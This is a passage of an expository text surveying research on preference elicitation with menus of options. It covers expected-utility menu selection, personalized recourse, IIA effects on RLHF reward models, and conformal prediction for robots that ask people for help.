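The version with probabilities handles mistakes better. In one model of noise, a person picks each option other than her favourite with a small fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, the menu of A and C is worth 6.8 instead of 7.33, and the question has the same value.

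When people sometimes choose wrongly, a longer menu can be worse. Adding C to a menu of A, B and D does no harm if everyone picks accurately. But if people have a 10% chance of picking each wrong option, adding C lowers the menu's value from 7.73 to 7.37, because it gives them another wrong option to pick. Viappiani and Boutilier therefore compare all menus of up to $k$ options under this error model, and the best of these menus is still a best question.

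The more common model is the logistic one, which extends Bradley–Terry to menus. Mistakes are frequent when options are close in value and rare when they are far apart. The exact equivalence fails here, but the best menu's EUS falls short of the best question's EPU by at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} L\left(\frac{k-1}{e}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how accurately people choose and $L$ is the Lambert W function, the inverse of $xe^x$. For a pair, this is about 0.28/γ. The loss is limited because a person rarely makes a mistake that would cost her a lot, and the mistakes she makes often cost little. The worst case for a pair is a gap of about 1.28/γ between the two options, which she gets wrong 22% of the time. In the example with A to D, if γ is 1, the shortfall for a pair is at most 0.28, compared with a menu value of about 7.3.

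With very noisy answers, the best menu and the best question can differ. In the five-item example with all weights equally likely and γ set to 1, the best pair to offer has an EUS of 0.555 and the best pair to ask about has an EPU of 0.570. But recommending one item without asking already achieves 0.55, so even the best question adds only about 0.02.

### Finding a good menu quickly

Checking every menu takes too long when there are many options. A database of 187 flats contains more than a million possible menus of three. The greedy algorithm starts with the best single option, then repeatedly adds whichever option raises the EUS most.

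In the example with A to D, the greedy algorithm picks C first, then A and B in either order. This menu is worth 8.67, about 90% of the best possible 9.67. The algorithm chose C when a single action had to serve everyone, and it can't replace C with D once only type 3 users still need C.

If people pick accurately, a greedy menu of $k$ options achieves at least $1 - ((k-1)/k)^k$ of the best possible value, both as a menu and as a question. That is 75% for two options, 70% for three and never less than 63%. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that adding an option to a menu never helps more than adding it to a smaller part of the same menu.

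Viappiani and Boutilier also turn the second step of their proof into an algorithm, which they call query iteration. It replaces each option on a menu with the item it would be best to recommend if the user picked that option, and repeats until the menu stops improving. Starting from the greedy menu of A, B and C, it replaces C with D and finds the best menu in one step. But it can stop at a menu that is not the best, so the result depends on the starting menu.

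On the database of 187 flats, finding the best menu of three took 98 seconds on average, compared with 0.07 seconds for the greedy algorithm and 0.01 seconds for query iteration. These times exclude updating the probabilities, which sometimes took another 30 to 60 seconds. Very large catalogues need other shortcuts. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) let the features of imaginary items vary continuously, adjust them to make the question more informative, and then replace each imaginary item with the nearest real one.

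### How many picks it took in simulations

Viappiani and Boutilier tested their methods on simulated users with randomly generated utility functions. The flats came from a real database of student accommodation and had ten features, such as price, size and distance from the university. With menus of two and accurate picks, the greedy method found a user's best flat after roughly 10 to 15 questions and did almost as well as an exact search. With menus of three, it needed about five questions when the picks had little noise and about 12 when they had more.

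The version without probabilities needed more questions. With menus of three, it recommended the best flat after about 25 questions but needed about 35 to prove that no other flat could be better. Menus of five cut these figures to about 10 and 20. When the menu instead showed the three flats with the lowest individual regret, the proof took about 50 questions.

The greedy method was less reliable on a database of 506 homes in Boston. When the answers were noisier, it usually found the best home but got stuck on a worse one in a few runs, while query iteration did well.

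These numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of rankings behind InstructGPT, but the task is much easier. The system has to find one item in a fixed list for one person, and it already knows which features matter and how they combine. The simulated users also never got tired or changed their minds.

### Menus of plans: PEAR

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a harder problem. Algorithmic recourse means finding changes a person could make to overturn an automated decision, such as a loan refusal. One plan might be to cut spending, which is poor advice for an applicant with high medical bills that the bank doesn't know about. Most earlier methods assume that a given change takes the same effort for everyone.

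Their system, PEAR, starts with a probability distribution over how hard each change would be for the user. It generates plans that would reverse the decision, uses the greedy algorithm to choose a menu of two or four, and asks her to pick one. It then updates its estimate of how hard each change is for her and generates new plans. How hard one change is can depend on others, since a degree might make it easier to get a better-paid job. People face decisions like these only a few times in their lives, so there is usually no record of past choices to learn from.

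De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on two public datasets, one about income and one about credit. They scaled regret so that 0 is the plan PEAR would find if it knew the user's true costs and 1 is the plan it would give an average user. After ten questions with four options each and accurate picks, regret was about 0.09 on the income data and 0.15 on the credit data. In the hardest setting, with two options and noisy picks, regret after ten picks was about 0.40 and 0.45, still less than half that of the average user's plan.

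When users' picks were noisy, PEAR's plans required an average of 147 units of effort from users on the income data and 100 on the credit data. FARE, the non-personalized planner that PEAR extends, averaged 286 and 162. Another planner, CSCF, came close to PEAR with 154 and 101, but it found a working plan for only 78% and 57% of users, while PEAR found one for 100% and 89%.

These users were all simulated too. De Toni and colleagues say that a proper test needs people who feel a machine has treated them unfairly, which is hard to arrange. Such a test would also show how difficult the questions are to answer. Comparing four multi-step plans takes much more thought than choosing between two short clips of a robot, so ten picks may be a considerable burden. Larger menus reduced regret in the simulations, but they give people more to read.

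### What the system must know in advance

Neither system trains a reward model on a collection of human judgements, but both keep an estimate of the user's utility and rely heavily on it. PEAR's planner uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on the user's estimated costs. An error in that estimate can lead to bad plans, much as one in a reward model can lead to bad outputs.

The estimate also needs a starting distribution. In the simulations with probabilities, Viappiani and Boutilier gave the system the correct one, from which they had drawn the users. Vendrov and colleagues say that in practice it typically comes from past interactions with other users. A new user may then need to answer only ten questions because thousands of earlier users supplied the rest of the data, which a fair count of the human feedback should include.

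If the starting distribution gives a type of user a probability of zero, no number of picks can correct it, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. Suppose the system in the example has no data on type 3 users, so it rules that type out. It will then calculate that A and B make a perfect menu. A type 3 user, who values neither, will pick one at random, and the system will classify her as type 1 or type 2. De Toni and colleagues warn of a milder problem, in which the starting distribution describes minority groups poorly and the system takes longer to learn what they want.

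Some errors matter less, such as ignoring how the cost of one change depends on others. When De Toni and colleagues removed all of this information from PEAR, the average cost of its plans on the income data rose from 147 to about 173, still far below FARE's.

The theorem also covers only one question at a time. The best single question may not be the best first question in a series, which is clearest in the version without probabilities. In the example with A to D, recommending C risks a regret of 4. Every question with two options can still leave a regret of 4, so by the one-step measure none is worth asking. But two questions in a row can remove all regret. The system asks "A or C?" and, if the answer is C, asks "B or C?". The answers identify the user's type. Planning whole sequences of questions would avoid this limitation, but Viappiani and Boutilier consider it impractical for any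 problem of realistic size. The theorem doesn't establish how many picks a system needs in total, which separate results on learning from choices among $k$ options address.

### Near-duplicate options

The logistic model and Plackett–Luce, which has the same form, both assume that the odds between two options never depend on the rest of the menu. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It makes both models estimate preferences wrongly from picks when menus contain near-duplicates. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed in *RLHF and IIA* that it can make a reward model give a higher score to the answer that most people like less.

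Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and every menu contains two answers of the more popular kind and one of the other. The two popular answers split their supporters and get 30% of the picks each, while the less popular one gets 40%. The reward model therefore scores the less popular answer higher, by log(4/3), or about 0.29. A policy trained on that reward will learn to produce the kind of answer most people like less. If the menu had one answer of each kind, the more popular answer would score higher.

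Xu and colleagues tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the human judges, and was told to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. The researchers trained one reward model on 800 pairs, with one answer from each system, and another on 800 menus, with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated judges picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both cases.

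The reward model trained on pairs predicted the judges' choices correctly about 70% of the time on new pairs. The one trained on menus of four was right less than half the time, worse than guessing. It tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher because the other three answers on each menu split 70% of the picks, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The reported results cover one question and involved no human judges, though the researchers say other questions gave similar results.

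DPO has the same problem. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with two kinds of people and two kinds of answer, when menus have three or more options. The failure is most likely when the starting model favours the popular kind of answer, because menus then tend to contain several popular answers, which split the vote. If 80% of the starting model's answers are of the popular kind and each menu has four answers, both RLHF and DPO produce the unpopular kind unless more than about 66% of people prefer the popular one.

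Splitting each pick into pairs, with the chosen answer beating each of the others, doesn't solve the problem in the example with 60% and 40%. The unpopular answer beats a particular popular one in 40% of the menus and loses to it in only 30%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a conversion of this sort could be more robust, though they expect it may have other flaws.

The problem is less severe for a system that keeps separate probabilities for different types of user. If two options are copies of A, a pick of either copy is evidence of a type 1 user, and the system doesn't treat the split between copies as a weaker preference for A. If it uses the logistic model for mistakes, it can still misestimate how often a particular person makes them. Choosing menus by EUS also gives little reason to include a copy, since a second A adds nothing when people pick accurately. The risk is greater when a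 language model drafts several replies for a customer-service agent and developers train on the agent's picks, because drafts from one model often have nearly the same content.

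## Robots that ask a multiple-choice question only when unsure

A household robot that showed its owner a menu at every step would ask dozens of questions a day, so it needs a rule for when to ask as well as what to put on the menu. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed a system called KnowNo that uses one rule for both. A language model suggests several next steps, and the system discards those that score below a threshold. The robot carries out the remaining step if there is only one, and asks a person to choose if there are several. The developers choose a success rate, such as 85%, and the method sets the threshold so that the robot reaches it, as long as certain assumptions hold. KnowNo uses an existing language model without further training and has no separate reward model.

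### Turning the next step into a question

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model reads a description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes, then writes four different next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list. It then asks the model to name the correct option with a single letter. The probability the model gives each letter is that option's score.

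Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against longer sentences, which tend to have lower probabilities regardless of their meaning. The difference between the two methods was largest for instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", where the options varied most in length. KnowNo kept 2.17 options on average and asked for help 79% of the time, while a version that scored sentences kept 4.06 options and asked every time.

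The scores are still unreliable as probabilities, since a model may give 0.9 to options that are right only 60% of the time. KnowNo therefore checks the scores against cases where somebody has already marked the right answer.

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning scores into a prediction set, a set of answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. It starts with a calibration set, here 400 situations like those the robot will face. A person marks the correct option in each, and the system subtracts the model's score for that option from 1. The lower the model scored the correct option, the closer the result is to 1.

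The system sorts the 400 results from smallest to largest. With $N$ cases and an error allowance of $\epsilon$, it takes the one at position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 400 cases and a 15% allowance, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, so it takes the 341st smallest. If that value is 0.8, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. In a new situation with scores of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, two options remain and the robot asks. With scores of 0.85, 0.10, 0.05, 0 and 0, only one remains and the robot acts.

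To prove this, suppose we computed the same result for the new situation and inserted it into the sorted list. If the new situation comes from the same source as the other 400, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 401 positions. The correct option stays on the menu if the result lands in one of the first 341, which has a probability of 341/401, just over 85%.

This argument holds even if the model's scores are poor. A poor model gives low scores to correct options, which lowers the threshold and makes the menus longer, so the robot asks more questions. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E. The system still found a right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

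The developers choose how often the menu should include the right answer, and that determines the menu's length. The wildfire game in the next section instead tunes the length by how well people do with the menu.

If the person always picks correctly, the robot can choose a wrong step only when the right one is missing from the menu. The 85% guarantee for menus is therefore also an 85% guarantee of completing the task, provided the robot can carry out the steps it chooses.

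### Tasks with several steps

The counting argument fails if the system applies it separately to each step of a longer task, because each action changes the situation the robot faces next. A guarantee for single steps would also be weak, because if errors were independent, an 85% success rate at each of five steps would mean only 44% for the whole task.

KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks instead. Someone labels the right action at every step, and the task's score is the lowest score among those actions. If the right actions scored 0.7, 0.25 and 0.6, the task scores 0.25. KnowNo sets the threshold from these task scores, and the robot applies it at every step. If the lowest score passes the threshold, all the others do too, so in at least 85% of tasks the right action is on every menu. The drawback is longer menus at the easy steps, because the threshold has to allow for the hardest one.

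### Adjusting for a fixed calibration set

The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new situations. In practice, developers collect one set and keep using it, and the rate for that set may be lower. With 400 cases and an allowed error rate of 15%, about one calibration set in a hundred would produce menus that include the right option less than 81% of the time.

Ren and colleagues correct for this by calibrating with a smaller allowance, $\hat\epsilon$. With probability $1-\delta$, the true rate for the set the developers happened to collect is at least

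$$\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}_{N+1-v,\,v}(\delta), \qquad v = \lfloor (N+1)\hat\epsilon \rfloor$$

which is the value that a Beta distribution with those two parameters falls below with probability δ. They set δ to 0.01. To be 99% sure of reaching 85% with 400 cases, the developers need an allowance of about 11%, which moves the threshold from the 341st smallest value to the 357th. Menus become a little longer, but the developers can use the same calibration set indefinitely. With this adjustment, the guarantee covers both single-step and multi-step tasks.

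### How often the robots asked

A simulated robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. Ren and colleagues made the instructions ambiguous in three ways and ran 200 trials of each, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo came closest to that target overall among the methods they compared. It asked for help in 18% of cases when the instruction used an unusual name for an object or colour, 69% when it was vague about position, and 79% when it was vague about number.

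The main comparison was with Simple Set, which adds options in order of score until their combined score passes a chosen threshold. In two experiments with real robots, the researchers set that threshold so that both methods would choose a correct plan equally often.

| Task and method | Target | Right plan chosen | Task completed | Average menu | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
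| Sorting food, Simple Set | none | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, Simple Set | none | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

Ren and colleagues summarise their results as a 10–24% reduction in help compared with the baselines. The reduction was 14 percentage points in both experiments in the table. The 24% figure came from the simulated instructions about position, at certain success rates. Another competing method, which ran the model 20 times with different examples, did well at lower success rates but needed 20 times as much computation.

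These robots still asked questions often, partly because the researchers designed the tasks to be ambiguous. KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials, in which the robot knew only some of the person's likes and dislikes and so had to ask or guess. A two-armed robot given only ambiguous instructions also asked in 92% of cases.

KnowNo also doesn't learn from the answers. If a person says today that she likes peanut butter, the threshold and the model stay the same, so the robot may ask again tomorrow. Viappiani and Boutilier's system, by contrast, updates its beliefs about the user after each choice.

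### What the guarantee assumes

The first assumption in these experiments is that the person answers correctly. In the sorting task, the researchers simulated the person's preferences. In the kitchen tasks, where the robot asked for help 67% of the time, a person who answered one question in twenty incorrectly could lower the success rate by about three percentage points. Mistakes would matter more in long tasks, where a single wrong answer can spoil the result.

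When several actions are acceptable, the proof for multi-step tasks requires the person to choose the one the model ranked highest, even if she would prefer another. KnowNo lists the options in order of score so that she can do this.

The theorem also requires new situations to resemble the calibration set. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) tested KnowNo on 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions, aiming to have the right option on the menu 85% of the time. It was there 80% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4. With only 100 scenes, the shortfall for GPT-3.5 could be due to chance. The result is mildly encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover a robot that moves from an office kitchen to a hospital.

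Calibration also needs human labels. Labelling 400 cases took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks (14 seconds per case) and four hours for multi-step tasks (36 seconds per case). Christiano and colleagues needed a similar amount of human effort to train simulated robots with comparisons, but KnowNo needs more human answers while it is in use.

The guarantee is also an average over all tasks. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo as bounding the risk of failure without verifying individual actions. Suppose a robot with an 85% success target asks about 70 of 100 tasks and gets them all right, then acts alone on the other 30 and gets half of them wrong. It has still met its target. Liang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem on household tasks that included safety hazards. KnowNo with GPT-4 had the right option on the menu 84.5% of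 the time, but when it acted without asking, it was wrong in 35% of cases.

### Introspective Planning

Liang and colleagues also found that KnowNo asked for help unnecessarily, on 51% of the unambiguous tasks in the same test. Their method, Introspective Planning, is designed to improve the scores before conformal prediction uses them.

The language model is first given 400 tasks with the valid options for each, and it explains why those options are valid. The system stores these explanations. When a new instruction arrives, the system finds the three most similar stored tasks, and the model reads their explanations before reasoning about the new one. The stored explanations are more reliable because the model sees the valid options before writing them. In two rival methods, the model wrote explanations without seeing the valid options, and they were often misleading.

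The table shows results on 200 household tasks with safety hazards. "Success" means the user's intended action was among the options the system kept. The direct version skips conformal prediction and has the model list the valid options itself.

| Model and method | Success | Asked for help | Asked when the task was clear | Wrong when acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, KnowNo | 84.5% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 27.3% |
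| GPT-3.5, Introspective Planning with conformal prediction | 85.0% | 71.5% | 9.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-3.5, direct version | 91.0% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4, KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4, Introspective Planning with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4, direct version | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

With conformal prediction, the explanations removed most of the unnecessary questions. The direct version did even better, although it has no guarantee. Comparing their success rates is a little unfair, because conformal prediction was set to a target of 85% and cuts options until it reaches that rate. But the direct version also asked better questions. With GPT-4, it listed exactly the valid options 93% of the time, compared with 58% for the conformal version and 37.5% for KnowNo. A developer with a strong model has to choose between the direct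 version's better test results and the conformal version's proven guarantee.

A menu that contains the right option can also contain an unsafe one. In a separate test limited to safety-critical situations, 64% of KnowNo's menus with GPT-4 included an unsafe option, compared with 6% for the direct version. The person choosing then has to spot the problem, for example that a bowl on the list can't go in a microwave.

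The explanations require more labelling in advance, since someone must mark the valid options for the stored tasks as well as for the 400 calibration cases. A smaller store of 100 to 200 tasks worked nearly as well.

### When the right action is missing from the menu

A person can pick only from the actions the language model generates, which may not include the right one. KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", covers this case. During calibration, it counts as the right answer when none of the other four is suitable. If it is on the menu and is right, the person tells the robot what to do instead. If the right action is missing and the fifth option scored too low to stay on the menu, the person stops the robot and the task fails.

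The guarantee therefore holds even if the model never suggests anything useful, but only because the person does the planning. Giving an instruction takes more thought than picking from a list, so a help rate that counts both equally can understate how much work the person does.

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, measured how often a language model's suggestions included a valid action. They had GPT-3.5 suggest four joint actions at a time for teams of simulated household robots. At least one was valid in 95% of steps for one robot, 85% for two, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Longer lists barely helped with three robots, where the figure was 52% with six suggestions and 48% with eight or ten. Each robot had 28 possible actions, so three robots had 21,952 combinations, and a short list could easily miss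 all the valid ones.

The S-ATLAS planner avoids guessing by having the model score all 28 actions for each robot. The robots choose in turn, and each robot's scores take into account what the others have chosen. An action can be missing only if the designers left it off the list. If more than one action remains, the robot can ask its teammates to choose again in a different order before it asks a person. In two of five examples, this left a single action, so no robot needed a person's help.

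With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, S-ATLAS completed 94.6% of missions and asked for help with 4.4% of decisions. With a 95% target, it completed 96.6% and asked for help with 8.1%. Weaker models asked more often, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters asked for help with 40% of decisions at the 95% target. Wang and colleagues also compared S-ATLAS with a version that scored every joint action for two robots. With Llama 3 and a 90% target, S-ATLAS asked for help with about 8% of decisions, and the joint version asked for help with about 30%.

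These help rates are far below KnowNo's, but the missions, such as delivering a tomato and an apple to the sink, were also much clearer. Listing every action is practical for a robot with five skills and twelve objects, but not for a system with open-ended actions, such as writing a reply to a customer.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic one piece at a time, consults a second model before asking a person. When the first model's set contains several answers, the second model produces its own set, and the system keeps only the answers that appear in both. If more than one remains, it asks a person. If none remain, the user can stop the translation. This reduces the number of questions, but the right answer now has to be in both sets. If each set misses it 5% of the time, the overlap can miss it up to 10% of the time, so each model has to meet a stricter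 target.

### Training a model to need less help

KnowNo and S-ATLAS apply conformal prediction to a model that was not trained to produce menus. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the model to produce shorter menus. It penalises a wrong action that scores above the threshold, but only when the right action is above it too. The model therefore learns to find the right action before it learns to exclude the others. The system recalculates the threshold regularly as the model changes.

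The test used a language model with a billion parameters, which controlled an agent in a grid world with six possible actions. Before training, the model needed help at every step. The comparison below is with a model trained on the same 4,000 missions without the extra penalty.

| Target | Help, ordinary training | Help, CoFineLLM | Missions without help, ordinary training | Missions without help, CoFineLLM |
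|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% of steps | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

The benefit shrinks as the target rises, and almost disappears at 96%. The last two columns show that help per step can understate how often a person must be available. At a 95% target, CoFineLLM asked for help at fewer than one step in ten, but half the missions still needed someone to be available.

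The researchers also tested the trained models, with the same threshold, on 80 missions in a different grid world that had traffic cones and fire hydrants in place of keys and balls. CoFineLLM asked at 6% of steps and completed 98% of missions, above the 95% target. The test was fairly easy, however, because the four kinds of mission were the same as before.

### When the plan is right but the robot fails

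In the kitchen experiment, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, because the robot carried out its chosen action successfully only about 86% of the time. Asking a person to choose between plans doesn't prevent these physical failures. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) points out that a robot can't ask for help with a failure it doesn't detect.

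In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot acts when it is confident and asks a question when the instruction is ambiguous. When its low-level controller can't do the job, it asks a person to correct the movement and later learns from the correction. The method uses conformal prediction to calibrate the choice among these three responses.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for the whole task, including the movements. Its system, R2-VLA, controls a robot arm directly from camera images and an instruction, using similar expert demonstrations as examples. A small added network estimates how far each proposed movement is from what an expert would do. If the estimate is too high, an expert supplies the movement instead of picking from a menu, because few people could choose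 between lists of joint angles.

To set the threshold, the researchers run complete tasks with each candidate value and count the robot's failures. A candidate passes only if the robot fails so rarely that luck is an unlikely explanation. With 200 trial runs and a permitted failure rate of 20%, for example, a single candidate passes with 95% confidence if the robot fails at most 30 times. The limit is stricter when there are several candidates. Among those that pass, the system uses the one that makes the robot ask least often.

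R2-VLA met its target in 11 of 12 simulated settings. With one of its three base models, it raised average success from 62.8% to 72.0%, with the expert making 49% of the decisions. Asking for help equally often but at random moments raised success to only 65.5%, so most of the gain came from the timing of the requests. On the hardest set of tasks, the expert made 66% of the decisions and the robot still succeeded only 43% of the time, which met the guarantee because the target was 40%. The expert was another trained system, so the experiments don't show how well a person would cope with so many requests.

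Unlike KnowNo, R2-VLA stores the expert's corrections and later uses them as examples. Over successive rounds, it succeeded more often and asked fewer questions. But each added example changes how the robot behaves, which invalidates the old threshold, so Liu and colleagues run new calibration tasks after every update.

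## Narrowing the choices of players in a wildfire game

A menu like KnowNo's usually includes the right action, but the person can still pick a wrong one. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) set the length of their menus by measuring how well people did with them. Participants played a wildfire-fighting game in which an AI agent ruled out some moves each turn and the player had to choose among the rest. With the best setting, players lost about 30% less forest than people playing without help, and about 2% less than the agent playing alone.

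Human–AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. Showing people a single recommendation often fails to achieve this, because they have to work out when to trust the system. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) describe the research on how to help people make that judgement as inconclusive. With a forced menu, people don't have to make it, because they can only choose from the options on the menu.

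### The game and the menus

The game takes place on a grid of 100 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. A healthy tile has between one and nine trees. On every turn, each burning neighbour has a 10% chance per tree of setting it alight, so a tile with five trees and two burning neighbours catches fire 75% of the time. A fire burns out after three turns. The player extinguishes one burning tile per turn with water. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

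The agent is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in 150,000 simulated games. Its reward came from counting the tiles that burned, so the system has no reward model. For each burning tile, the network estimates how well the rest of the game would go if the water went there.

To build a menu, the system rescales these estimates so that the best tile scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It then draws a small random boost, $W$, and adds it to every score except the best one. A tile stays on the menu if its boosted score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best:

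$$\tilde q(a) + W \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Suppose five tiles are burning, with scores of 1.00, 0.93, 0.80, 0.30 and 0, and the boost is 0.02. If ε is 0.1, a tile needs a boosted score of at least 0.9 to be on the menu. Only the first two tiles qualify, since the second has a boosted score of 0.95 and the third has 0.82. If ε is 0.2, the third tile qualifies too. When ε is 0, the menu almost always has a single tile, so the agent is in effect playing alone, and when ε is 1, the menu has every tile, so the player gets no help.

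The menu's length also varies from turn to turn at the same ε. If the second-best tile had scored only 0.5, the player would have had no choice at ε = 0.1. Players therefore have a choice mainly when the agent rates several tiles almost equally.

### Why the results change smoothly with ε

Without the random boost, a tiny change in ε could abruptly alter a menu. In the example, raising ε from 0.069 to 0.07 would add the second tile to the menu. If the same gap came up often, average results could jump between two nearby settings, and we would learn little about one by testing the other.

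The boost makes the second tile's chance of being on the menu rise gradually with ε instead of jumping. In the study, $W$ was the absolute value of a normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$ = 0.01. The second tile is then on the menu 5% of the time at ε = 0.05, 32% at 0.06, 62% at 0.065, and always from 0.07 upwards.

Straitouri and colleagues prove a general version of this. When ε changes to ε′, each possible menu becomes more or less probable, and the sizes of these changes add up to at most

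$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}\,|\varepsilon - \varepsilon'|$$

With σ at 0.01, this is about 160 times the change in ε, regardless of the number of actions. Players' results depend on ε only through the menus they see, so their average result can't change abruptly either. Mathematicians call a function with a limit on its steepness Lipschitz continuous, and the limit is its Lipschitz constant, $L$.

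### How the tuning algorithm finds the best setting

The researchers treat the search for the best ε as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm tries out options to find the one with the highest average payoff. Each option is a value of ε, and each trial is a whole game played by a person.

Their algorithm first splits the range from 0 to 1 in half. People play four games at the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75. If one average is far enough below the other, the algorithm drops that half. It then halves each remaining interval and collects 16 games at each new midpoint, then 64 in the next round, and so on until it has used up its budget of games. An interval of length $\ell$ survives if its average is within $(2 + L/2)\,\ell$ of the best average, so the test becomes stricter as the intervals shrink. Smoothness makes it reasonable to drop an interval after testing one point. If results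 can't change steeply, no point in a short interval can be much better than its midpoint.

The proof gives a value of $L$ equal to about 1.6 million times the largest possible reward for one turn. This is far too high to be useful, and the researchers used 150 instead. With the number of games they chose for each round, the proof's upper limit on the probability of failure is above 1, so it guarantees nothing for this experiment.

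The algorithm did work well in practice. Using results from the human games, it found better values of ε than a simple method that divided the same number of games evenly among 100 values. One run had a budget of 30,000 games, almost twice as many as people had played, so it had to reuse results. At the study's cost of about 33p per game, a live run of that size would cost around £10,000.

### What the 16,000 games showed

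Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. After a short tutorial and a comprehension check, each person played ten games across several values of ε. The researchers tested about 40 values, most of them between 0 and 0.3, with 400 games at each. The games at ε = 1 served as the unaided condition. The researchers paid everyone £9 an hour and doubled the pay of the top tenth.

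The reward is minus the number of tiles that caught fire, with later losses counting slightly less. At the best ε, players with menus earned an average reward 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the agent. If unaided players lost 100 tiles over several games, the agent would lose about 72 and players with menus about 70. The agent accounts for nearly all of the improvement over unaided play.

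Players did best with ε around 0.1, which restricts them to tiles that the agent rates close to its highest-rated tile. They also beat the agent at several other values of ε. For the statistical test, the researchers pooled the games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, and found that the results differed significantly from those of both the agent and unaided players (p = 0.01).

This is reasonable evidence that the players helped, but not by much. Even if the agent lost half the map, a 2.31% improvement would save only about one extra tile per game. The researchers also picked the best of about 40 settings and measured its advantage on the same games they used to pick it, which tends to exaggerate it a little.

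### How a weaker player can improve a stronger agent

People can add value when they know something the agent doesn't. A doctor, for example, learns things from talking to a patient that are never entered in the database. De Toni and colleagues remark that without such extra information, one could argue that complementarity would not be worth pursuing. But in the wildfire game, the network received the same game state that players saw on screen, so the players' contribution must have come from making different mistakes than the network did.

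*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) works out when different mistakes are enough for an algorithm and a person to choose better together than either would alone. In its model, the two rank the same items independently. The algorithm shows the top few items on its list, and the person picks the one they ranked highest.

Suppose there are three tiles, A, B and C, from best to worst, and the agent offers the player a menu of its top two. The agent ranks the tiles C, A, B and the player ranks them B, A, C, so neither would choose A on their own. But the menu leaves out B, so the player chooses A, which they prefer to C.

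The partnership can also do worse than the agent alone. If the agent ranks the tiles A, C, B and the player ranks them B, C, A, the agent alone would have been right, but the player picks C. Donahue and colleagues prove that every lucky combination has exactly one unlucky counterpart, which they find by swapping A with whichever tile the agent put first. The partnership therefore beats the agent only if the lucky combinations are more likely overall than the unlucky ones.

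To compare the probabilities, they use the Mallows model, in which each pair of items in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If that factor is $e$ (about 2.7) for both partners, each of them alone puts A first 66.5% of the time, and together they choose A 69.3% of the time. Five of the six lucky combinations are exactly as likely as their counterparts, so the whole gain comes from the sixth, in which the agent ranks the tiles C, A, B and the player ranks them correctly. Its counterpart is much rarer because the player would have to get the order exactly backwards. In this example, then, the player helps by correcting the agent when it puts the worst tile first.

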